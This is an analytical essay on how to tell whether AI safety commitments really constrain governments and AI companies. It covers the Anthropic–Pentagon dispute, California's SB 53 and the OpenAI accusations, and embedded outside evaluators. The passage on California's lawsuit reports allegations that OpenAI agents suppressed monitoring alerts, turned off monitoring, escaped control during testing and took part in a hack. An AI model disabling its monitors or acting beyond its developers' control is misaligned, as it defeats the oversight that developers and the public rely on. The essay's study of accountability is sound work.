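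If the Department did not want to do either of the things Anthropic prohibited, the restrictions would have changed little in practice. It could still object on principle, since voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. But Directive 3000.09 is the Department's own policy, which it can rewrite whenever it likes. A clause in Anthropic's contract would still have applied after a rewrite. A government would therefore have made the same argument about authority whether it was sincere about human judgement or wanted to keep the option of abandoning it.

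Anthropic's refusal is clearer evidence that a norm constrained someone. The company knew what Hegseth had threatened and kept the two limits anyway. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic later presented evidence of possible contract cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. The company also gained publicity, but could hardly have counted on that to make up for such losses. The Department found other suppliers. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes agreements in May with eight leading AI companies to put their systems on classified networks.

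### What the courts decided

The government justified the designation in a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, an under secretary of war. It was dated 2 March, three days after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also complained that the company wanted limits stricter than the law, and that it had sought a role in approving operations, questioned one use of its technology, and become "increasingly hostile" in the press.

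Judge Rita Lin, who heard the case in California, compared these reasons with what the government had done. Anthropic could not access a model once the Department had deployed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, which would have meant that the company was essential to national security. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about the contract, "we are very close here". In April officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos.

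On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair process and violated the 2010 law Hegseth had cited. She also confirmed that the Department was free to choose another supplier. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, replied in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that she had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

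The government did better in the federal appeals court in Washington, where Anthropic had challenged a parallel designation under a separate 2018 law. In April the judges refused to suspend the designation and said that Anthropic's refusal to authorise the two uses had been the "impetus" for it, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. On 25 September they ruled for the Department, two to one. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as saying that the Department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work that the Department considered authorised and necessary. The majority found "ample support" for treating this as a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

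The rulings conflict less than they seem to. The Department may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but Lin found that the government had no legal basis for the much broader measures it announced in February. The judges also considered somewhat different dangers. Lin stressed that Anthropic could not alter a deployed model, while Katsas worried about how it might design one. Lin answered that the Department and outside firms test every new version before approving it.

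Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposed American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by 20 November. On that date, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

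Lin could test the government's reasons because she had internal memoranda, private emails and sworn statements. People trying to tell whether an excuse is a pretext seldom have such material. Even with a court record, judges disagreed about whether the Department's fear was reasonable.

### When nobody has to explain

States gave these explanations because someone objected in public. In *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* (2018), Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss argue that norms about human control over weapons can change without any public argument. They criticise other scholars for concentrating on how governments debate norms in speeches and treaty negotiations, because armed forces also make norms as they design, test and use weapons. If engineers build a system that gives its operator ten seconds to object, and crews get used to it, ten seconds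 can come to seem an appropriate amount of human control.

Their 2022 book, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms*, applies this argument to air defence. Incoming missiles move so fast that armed forces have for decades used systems that can detect, track and fire at them with little human help. The operator's job is increasingly to watch the system and occasionally stop it. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq, killing both crew members, after the system mistook it for an enemy missile. The operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Investigators looked for faults in equipment, procedures and training. Nobody had to justify a departure from human control, because a human had formally made the decision.

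When a state departs from a commitment gradually, no single step clearly breaks a rule, so nobody accuses the state and it offers no excuse. An observer who looks for excuses will find none and may conclude that the norm is secure, even though it now requires much less. For example, a state can still truthfully say that humans make the final decision after the time they take has fallen from two hours to 20 seconds.

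The Anthropic dispute offers a small example of how a contract can remove an occasion for a state to explain itself. According to Michael, Anthropic suggested in December 2025 that the Department could call it during an operation to ask for an exception to one of its limits. He took this as a demand for a role in military decisions, and an officer would understandably not want to call a supplier in the middle of a battle. But each call would also have required the Department to give someone outside government a reason. Under a contract that permits all lawful uses, the Department would not have to ask for exceptions or give those reasons.

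One difficulty with Bode and Huelss's argument is that people may not think what they routinely do is right. Some of the officers who described 20-second reviews to Abraham were evidently troubled by them, so they still held the older standard even though their work no longer met it. Public debate has also continued, with governments discussing autonomous weapons at UN meetings in Geneva since 2014. Still, Abraham's readers learned about the reviews only because officers were willing to describe them.

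### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's preferred term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that companies developing frontier models should establish:

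- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep them from hacking other systems
- an internal team that makes sure these controls work and that someone fixes any problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

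The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. It makes every company responsible for developing its own technology safely, according to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Trump signed the accord, but all four duties fall on the companies, so the government has almost nothing to violate. The vice president praised this preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

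The accord originally had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the ones the companies agreed to on 3 December. By 31 December, each company must form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it must have minimum standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

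None of these dates had passed by 6 December, and no departure appears to have needed explaining yet. The companies have also left themselves room to avoid explaining one. If a company promised to aim for a board committee meeting in January and the committee meets in March, the company has not broken its promise. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract. Some of the commitments are also easy for companies that already use outside reviewers, as Anthropic does. The promise to stop models hacking other systems requires much more, but if a model breaks into someone's computers before February, its developer can reply that the minimum standards were not yet due.

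### Different reasons for different audiences

| Government | Commitment | Explanation | Type | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | High-risk duties from August 2026 | Standards and authorities were not ready, and businesses needed simpler rules | Mostly applicatory, about timing | Businesses and EU lawmakers |
| United Kingdom | Binding rules for the most powerful models | Ministers were refining their proposals, and existing regulators could handle most AI | Applicatory, verging on justificatory | Parliament |
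| Israel | Analysts verify each target | Lavender was only a database, and directives required independent review | Denial | Foreign journalists and governments |
| United States | Appropriate human judgement over force | Elected leaders decide military uses within the law, and Anthropic was untrustworthy | Dispute over authority, with no clear departure | The American public, then the courts |

Most of these governments' explanations were applicatory, meaning that they disputed when, where or through whom a norm applied. None of the governments said that AI needs no safety rules or that machines should kill without human judgement. Hegseth's attack on "utopian idealism" came closest to open rejection, but he still insisted on lawful use.

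The audience affected what kind of reason each government gave. The Commission needed lawmakers to vote for its delay, so it relied on a missed deadline that they could verify. The IDF, answering foreign readers who could not see its files, described its directives. American officials changed their reasons when the audience changed. On social media, Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and Hegseth accused it of arrogance. In court, the government's lawyers argued that Anthropic might sabotage its own model. That argument came from Michael's memorandum. The law had required Hegseth to make a written determination before he could exclude a supplier.

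The amount of effort also seems to have depended more on procedure than on how strongly anyone held the norm. The Commission had to publish a detailed legislative proposal because the AI Act had fixed the date in law. British ministers had set no legal date, so they could answer a question in Parliament with a sentence or two.

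## What does an explanation show when the law requires it?

Like the European Commission, the largest AI developers are now legally required to explain themselves. A California law in force since January 2026 requires them to publish a reason whenever they materially change their safety frameworks, so the mere fact that a company has given one is no longer informative.

Suppose ten developers weaken their frameworks in the same year, and four choose to explain why. An observer might guess that those four care more about the norm, or at least about the people who believe in it. If the law requires reasons, all ten will publish some, and the observer can compare only what the reasons contain, whether they are true, and what happens to developers whose reasons are bad. But the public also learns about changes that six of the developers would have made quietly.

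### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025, a year after vetoing a broader bill. An analysis for the California Legislature called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency to make developers accountable.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law's text. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. The law requires a framework only from a "large frontier developer", meaning a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

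The framework must describe how the company handles ten subjects, such as assessing whether a model could cause a catastrophe, reducing that risk, and securing unreleased weights. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

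SB 53 requires the company to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, so the state can enforce previously voluntary promises once the company includes them. But the company chooses what to promise, and SB 53 doesn't require it to pause or to set its danger thresholds at any particular level.

If the company makes a "material modification", it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so the reasons can appear a month after the change. The text does not define "material" or specify whether the company must keep following the old version until it publishes the new one.

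SB 53 also requires a report with each new frontier model, which makes the excuses that Google and OpenAI used in 2025 harder to use. Whether a model counts as "frontier" now depends on a numerical threshold. Google could still try calling a release experimental, because the law exempts models shared mainly for development or evaluation, but that would be hard to argue for a model that anyone with a free account could use.

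Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. Large developers also may not make such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties. These depend on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation, which is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in just over $500 million.

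### What happens if the reasons are poor

| What a large developer does | Likely result under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Breaks its published framework | A penalty of up to $1 million |
| Materially changes the framework and gives no reason within 30 days | A penalty of up to $1 million |
| Gives a weak or vague reason that is true | Probably nothing |
| Gives a materially false reason | A penalty of up to $1 million, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith |

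SB 53 sets no standard for the quality of a justification and does not require an official to approve it. The attorney general could argue that an empty sentence is not a justification, but no court appears to have decided how much a company must write.

Anthropic's revisions to its voluntary policy suggest how a company might explain a change. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had changed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". Readers can't tell from that reason whether the new threshold was stricter. A company can also avoid giving a reason by deciding that a change is not material. In May 2025, Anthropic widened the group of insiders that its ASL-3 security did not have to stop, and described the revision as "minor". The group had included only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the revision added other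 sophisticated insiders and any insider a state had compromised.

SB 53 is tougher on false reasons, but a pretext can consist entirely of true statements. Suppose a company drops an expensive safety test to catch up with a rival and truthfully announces that the test had scientific flaws. To show that the announcement was misleading, the attorney general would probably need internal messages or a witness, as Judge Lin had in Anthropic's case against the Department of War. SB 53 makes such evidence somewhat easier to get. It protects employees who work on these risks if they report violations to the attorney general, and it requires developers to keep for five years anything they redact from a published document.

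The ban on false statements also gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague justifications, so specific figures and test results can still be good evidence even when the law requires the explanation.

### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic supported SB 53, partly because it would stop companies from quietly abandoning their transparency practices as competition grew. In December 2025 it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the requirements of SB 53 and other regulations. The framework covers hacking, the danger of a model sabotaging its developer's work or escaping control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Responsible Scaling Policy remained a separate, voluntary document about what Anthropic considers best practice.

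Anthropic has to publish a justification if it materially changes the compliance framework. It apparently does not have to publish one for a change to the Responsible Scaling Policy, unless that change also affects the compliance framework. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense and leaves the statutory definition to separate documents.

SB 53 probably did not require Anthropic to explain why it withdrew its promise to pause in February 2026. Its long explanation is therefore better evidence of what it thought it owed its audience than a required one would have been. But without a requirement, Anthropic could also leave things out. GovAI found that the new policy no longer covered radiological and nuclear risks or mentioned cyber operations, and that Anthropic gave no reason for removing them. If Anthropic had removed those subjects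 from its SB 53 compliance framework, the law would very likely have required it to publish a justification.

The attorney general could challenge this separation. SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, whatever the company calls them, and Anthropic accepts that the voluntary policy may serve some regulatory requirements. The ban on misleading statements also covers what a developer says in any document about managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic could probably have said nothing about the February rewrite, but it could not legally mislead people about how it would manage those risks.

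### Britain's experience with compulsory explanations

For more than thirty years, British companies have had to explain departures from a code of good conduct. After a series of corporate scandals, a committee led by Sir Adrian Cadbury published a code for company boards in 1992. It covered matters such as how many independent directors a board should have and whether one person should be both chair and chief executive. Companies listed in London could ignore any provision, but they had to disclose this and give their reasons. Shareholders, not a regulator, judged whether the reasons were good, and they could complain, sell their shares or vote against directors. This arrangement is known as "comply or explain".

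In *Corporate Governance in the UK* (2010), Sridhar Arcot, Valentina Bruno and Antoine Faure-Grimaud followed 245 non-financial companies among the 350 largest on the London market from 1998 to 2004. They recorded which provisions each company had departed from and graded its explanations by how much they revealed about its particular circumstances. The share of companies that complied fully rose from about a tenth to more than half. But companies gave no reason for about 17 per cent of departures, although the listing rules required one, and they often used standard wording for the rest. A typical example would be a statement that the board considers its present arrangements appropriate.

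They found little sign that shareholders did anything about this, and companies could repeat a poor explanation year after year. Iain MacNeil and Xiao Li had suggested why in a 2006 study of large companies that repeatedly departed from the code. Investors seemed to tolerate the departures as long as the shares performed well, and to pay little attention to the companies' reasons for them.

The duty to explain may have caused the rise in compliance, since complying is often easier than defending an exception every year. Karnofsky noticed a similar effect at Anthropic, where the prospect of explaining a change discouraged staff from loosening safeguards. But the code was also revised in 2003, and investors were demanding better boards for other reasons, so the duty to explain cannot account for the whole rise. Some companies may also have adopted arrangements that did not suit them just to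 avoid explaining an exception.

Arcot and Bruno also compared explanations with company performance in *One Size Does Not Fit All, After All*. Companies that departed from the code for genuine reasons of their own did better than the others, including those that complied fully. The reasons may not have caused the better results, since well-run companies might write better explanations. Either way, a reader could have learned something from the explanations that they could not have learned from a list of compliant companies.

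Shareholders did sometimes object. In 2008 the retailer Marks & Spencer made its chief executive, Sir Stuart Rose, chair as well. It wrote to shareholders to explain the decision and promised to end the arrangement by 2011. About a fifth of votes at that year's annual meeting did not support his re-election, and in 2009 nearly 38 per cent backed a call for an independent chair sooner. A new chief executive took over in May 2010. Critics had been able to dispute a definite end date, and Marks & Spencer was famous enough for newspapers to cover the dispute.

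Regulators later tried to improve the explanations. The European Commission reported in 2011 that European companies did not adequately explain more than 60 per cent of their departures from national codes. In 2012 the Financial Reporting Council, which maintains the British code, advised companies to give the background, a reason specific to the company, any steps taken to reduce the risk and, if the departure was temporary, a date for returning to compliance. The Council was still publishing advice on how to avoid vague explanations in 2021.

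There are two reasons to expect SB 53's justifications to be worse than the British ones. British companies must measure themselves against a code that someone else wrote, while each AI developer writes its own framework and can avoid awkward explanations by promising little. British shareholders can also vote against a director whose explanation they dislike, but Californians have no such vote over AI developers. On the other hand, a British company can depart from the code if it gives a reason, while a large AI developer must follow its framework until it changes it, or risk a state penalty.

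### Accusations that OpenAI broke its own frameworks

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, made the first prominent accusation under SB 53, against OpenAI. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that, because of this rating, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developers' intentions, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI disputed this, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

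Before SB 53, that would have been an ordinary argument about how a norm applied, but now the answer could determine whether OpenAI had broken the law. A company can still benefit from having written an ambiguous rule, especially since SB 53 excuses statements about compliance that were reasonable and made in good faith.

In May, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal obligations. In it, the company committed to rating each new model from one to three in four categories: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In September, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had published no such ratings for the preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself or GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project counted at least three violations. OpenAI said it was "confident"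 that it was complying. It also said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and that the newer document explained how its practices matched regulatory requirements.

OpenAI had assessed these models under the Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control. The missing ratings matter because SB 53 requires developers to publish summaries of the assessments their frameworks call for, along with the results. Even if OpenAI did the assessments privately, it may have failed to publish what the law requires. If each release counted as one violation, California could collect at most $3 million for all three.

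California does not appear to have brought a case over either accusation. An attorney general with a new law and many possible targets may take a long time to choose a case, so the lack of one is weak evidence that OpenAI complied. Without a case, companies also still have little idea how strictly the state will interpret their frameworks.

### The California lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* bases the suit on the state's Unfair Competition Law and its rules on public nuisance, not on SB 53. A breach of SB 53 could still matter indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful business practices as well as unfair or fraudulent ones.

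State officials said the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Most of the incidents that developers must report involve death, injury or a disaster on the scale the law defines as catastrophic. The remaining kind involves a model deceiving its own developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The attackers reached five customer datasets, which was a serious breach but fell far short of $1 billion in damage. In August OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, asked California to extend it to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

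The reporting threshold does not explain why Bonta didn't also sue over OpenAI's framework, since the Midas Project had already published its accusations. He may have preferred the older laws because they offer stronger remedies. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that he is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, court orders to change OpenAI's practices, and any profits from the alleged violations. The maximum penalty for a single breach of SB 53 is $1 million, as much as one defendant would owe for 400 violations at $2,500 each. But SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines, and an order to change how OpenAI tests its models could cost the company far more than $1 million. Bonta could also still bring a case under SB 53. His office was monitoring the whole industry's compliance with California law when it subpoenaed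 OpenAI at the end of September, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026).

Although the suit does not rest directly on SB 53, it concerns the same gap between what a developer promises and what it does. Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public by claiming that it tested models under strict control and constant supervision. He also says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. No court has ruled on these allegations. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singled the company out for a problem every major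 AI lab had identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published since July.

Some of OpenAI's disclosures became evidence against it. According to Boone, Bonta cited OpenAI's October report that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts and turned off monitoring, and a later research paper that found more capable models harder to supervise. Other developers may conclude that publishing less is safer. But Bonta also accuses OpenAI of hiding dozens of incidents, so a company that publishes less could face the same accusation.

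## Which behaviours would separate constraint from ritual compliance?

A court can order OpenAI to hand over documents that would show whether its conduct matched what it disclosed. Other outsiders usually have to judge from public behaviour, and some kinds of behaviour are much better evidence than others. A calculation with invented figures shows how large the difference can be.

Suppose 200 companies have each departed from a safety commitment. The commitment generally constrains 100 of them, and the other 100 comply only ritually, so a company picked at random is equally likely to be either kind. Suppose 80 per cent of the constrained companies explain their departure, as do 60 per cent of the ritual ones, and that 30 per cent of the constrained companies have given up something of value on another occasion to stay within the norm, compared with 5 per cent of the ritual ones.

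| What the observer sees | Constrained companies | Ritual companies | Chance that the commitment constrains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| An explanation | 80 | 60 | 57% |
| Silence | 20 | 40 | 33% |
| An explanation and costly restraint | 24 | 3 | 89% |
| An explanation but no costly restraint | 56 | 57 | 50% |

An explanation barely changes the odds that a company is constrained, because most companies of both kinds give one. Silence changes the odds more. Costly restraint changes them most, because it is six times as common among the constrained companies. If the law requires an explanation, all 200 companies give one, and the chance that any one of them is constrained stays at 50 per cent.

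Nobody has measured these rates for AI companies, and a different guess can reverse the result. Brunsson argued that talk can compensate for inaction. If he is right, companies that comply only ritually may explain themselves more often than constrained ones. If the 80 and 60 per cent were swapped, an explanation would lower the chance of constraint to 43 per cent.

The calculation also assumes that, within each group, companies that explain themselves are no more likely than the others to show costly restraint. That may be false, because a ritual company running a publicity campaign might do both. If all five of the ritual companies that show restraint also explain themselves, the 89 per cent falls to 83 per cent.

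### Seven tests

Costly restraint is one of seven kinds of behaviour that an observer could check.

| Test | If the norm constrains | If compliance is ritual | Where to look | How to fake it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs borne | The company gives up time, revenue or a release it wanted | It gives up only what it was going to lose anyway | Earlier schedules, computing budgets, rivals' releases | Call an ordinary delay a safety measure |
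| Timing of rule changes | Rules change well before they bind, or get stricter afterwards | Rules loosen when they are about to stop something | Dated versions of policies, dates of tests | Write rules too vague to bind |
| Internal reasons | Staff give one another the reasons the public hears | Staff discuss rivals or appearances, and the public hears about science | Court records, leaks, outside reviewers | Keep the real reasons out of writing |
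| Exceptions | They are narrow, and the company accepts them from rivals | They are broad, and the company objects when rivals use them | Comments on rivals' conduct, later releases | Word an exception so that only one company qualifies |
| Repair | The company fixes the breach and does not repeat it | It apologises and does the same again | The next comparable release | Fix only what critics noticed |
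| Outside access | Outsiders choose what to examine and publish bad findings | Outsiders see a selection, and the company edits their reports | Contracts, notices of redactions, refused requests | Choose friendly reviewers with narrow tasks |
| Penalties | Staff, customers or peers punish a breach | Nobody reacts for long | Resignations, lost contracts, rivals' statements | Discourage staff from speaking |

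It is hard to judge what a company gave up to follow a norm without knowing what it had planned. If its releases usually slip by four weeks and it announces a six-week delay for safety, the norm may account for only two of those weeks. A schedule the company gave investors or suppliers before the safety problem arose would be good evidence of its original plan. When Anthropic delayed a training run in November 2026, it named the original starting month, but only when it announced the delay.

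The timing of a rule change is ambiguous when a company can see that the rule will soon bind. No model had triggered Anthropic's promise to pause when the company withdrew it, but its leaders thought that one might within two years. Outsiders could keep applying the old rule to new models and look for the first one it would have stopped. If that model appears a month after the change, the company probably had it in mind, but if none appears for five years, the change has made little difference.

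Anthropic's July 2026 revision, which narrowed the definition of a highly capable model, deserves this kind of scrutiny. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) later considered the models Anthropic had in mid-July. METR agreed that their catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. Someone would have to read the internal discussion to find out whether Anthropic changed the definition with those models in mind, because the timing alone does not prove it.

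METR was able to compare a public document with a private one. In its public Risk Report in August, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Anthropic was less certain in the private version, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

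The public statement matched Anthropic's best estimate, so it was not false. But it left out the doubt, which mattered because Anthropic had originally used a doubling in the pace of AI progress to define a highly capable model. Without the private version, outsiders could not have known that the company was so close to its own threshold.

An observer can test an exception to a norm by asking whether the company claiming it would accept it from a rival. In July 2025 safety researchers at OpenAI criticised xAI for releasing Grok 4 without a safety report, three months after OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without one. This is limited evidence of a double standard, because the researchers were not speaking for OpenAI and Grok 4 was closer to the frontier than GPT-4.1. A company could settle such doubts by stating in advance which of its future models an exception would cover, since it would not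 yet know which models it would want to excuse.

A developer repairs a violation by following the norm in the next comparable case, as Google did when it published Gemini 3 Pro's model card on time. A repair is better evidence of constraint if no new law required it.

Penalties are evidence that violating a norm has consequences, but they affect a company's conduct only if it expects them. A norm that works well may produce few penalties because hardly anyone violates it. Companies can also weaken penalties from staff by making staff afraid to speak. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety employees, who later said they were worried that the company was retreating from a promise to let outside evaluators in. Even if the firings had nothing to do with those concerns, the remaining staff may become more careful about what they say.

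### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside testers often received a model only shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and a tester who sees only the finished model cannot check these. The argument is sound, although Apollo evaluates models and wanted this kind of work.

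An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside the company. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of them "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Their tasks would include reporting incidents and verifying that the company kept its safety commitments. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon made a similar promise. Amodei also said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence".

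*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 2026) cites two people familiar with the talks who said that both companies were privately seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The fear is reasonable, but the facts a company most wants to hide from rivals may be the ones a reader needs to judge how dangerous a model is.

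*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI insisted on strict control until at least 5 October, and that Anthropic's talks with some reviewers seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that reviewers it had worked with before decide what to publish, but it reserves the right to approve reports by firms still getting to know its models. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove secret details, not to sign off on entire reports.

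On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes the terms. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with access similar to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require them to redact sensitive information in categories set beforehand, but it decides what falls into those categories.

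METR had been examining Anthropic since August for a separate report on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to it for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic could redact anything in this report that was not public, and did so heavily. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk.

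Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A company would want to withhold such information if it feared a dangerous race or wanted to protect its commercial lead, and readers cannot tell which motive mattered more. But METR was free to share its main conclusions, to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and to list the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also published its doubts about the early warning threshold, which Anthropic cannot have welcomed. This is more openness than we would expect from ritual compliance, though METR's overall judgement that the risk was low made publication easier.

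OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors. Apollo will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers. METR will examine the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will review OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly report to OpenAI's own researchers.

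Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot that gives Transluce staff, whom OpenAI must approve, six weeks of access to a handful of models, starting in early December. They can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI sees the report in advance and can request redactions of non-public information, though Transluce may say publicly if the redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete version.

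Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo had argued in September that some of the most severe risks come from such models. If Transluce finds a serious fault in one of them, the committee will learn about it but the public will not.

Apollo's agreement covers two reports over four months. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. The terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) allow Apollo to say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. The confirmation rule protects OpenAI from an employee's mistake, but it also gives the company early warning of anything awkward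 that an employee has revealed.

OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication. In September, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) described the company's principles for assessors, which include time to fix problems before the public hears about them. Security researchers often give software companies the same time, because publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. But a delay can make a finding useless. If a company replaces its main model every three months, a report that arrives three months late describes a model that few people still use.

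Restrictions like these limit what readers can learn from a report that finds nothing wrong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has a 50 per cent chance of having a serious hidden fault. An evaluator with narrow access would find half of these faults and could publish 60 per cent of its discoveries in a form that readers can understand. Readers would hear about only 30 per cent of serious faults, so a clean report should lower their estimate from 50 to about 41 per cent. If the evaluator could find 90 per cent of faults and publish them all, a clean report should lower it to about 9 per cent. Allowing evaluators to disclose that they have redacted something recovers some of the difference, because readers at least know that the report is not clean.

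Altman had promised employee-like access, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, one of the three fired employees, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

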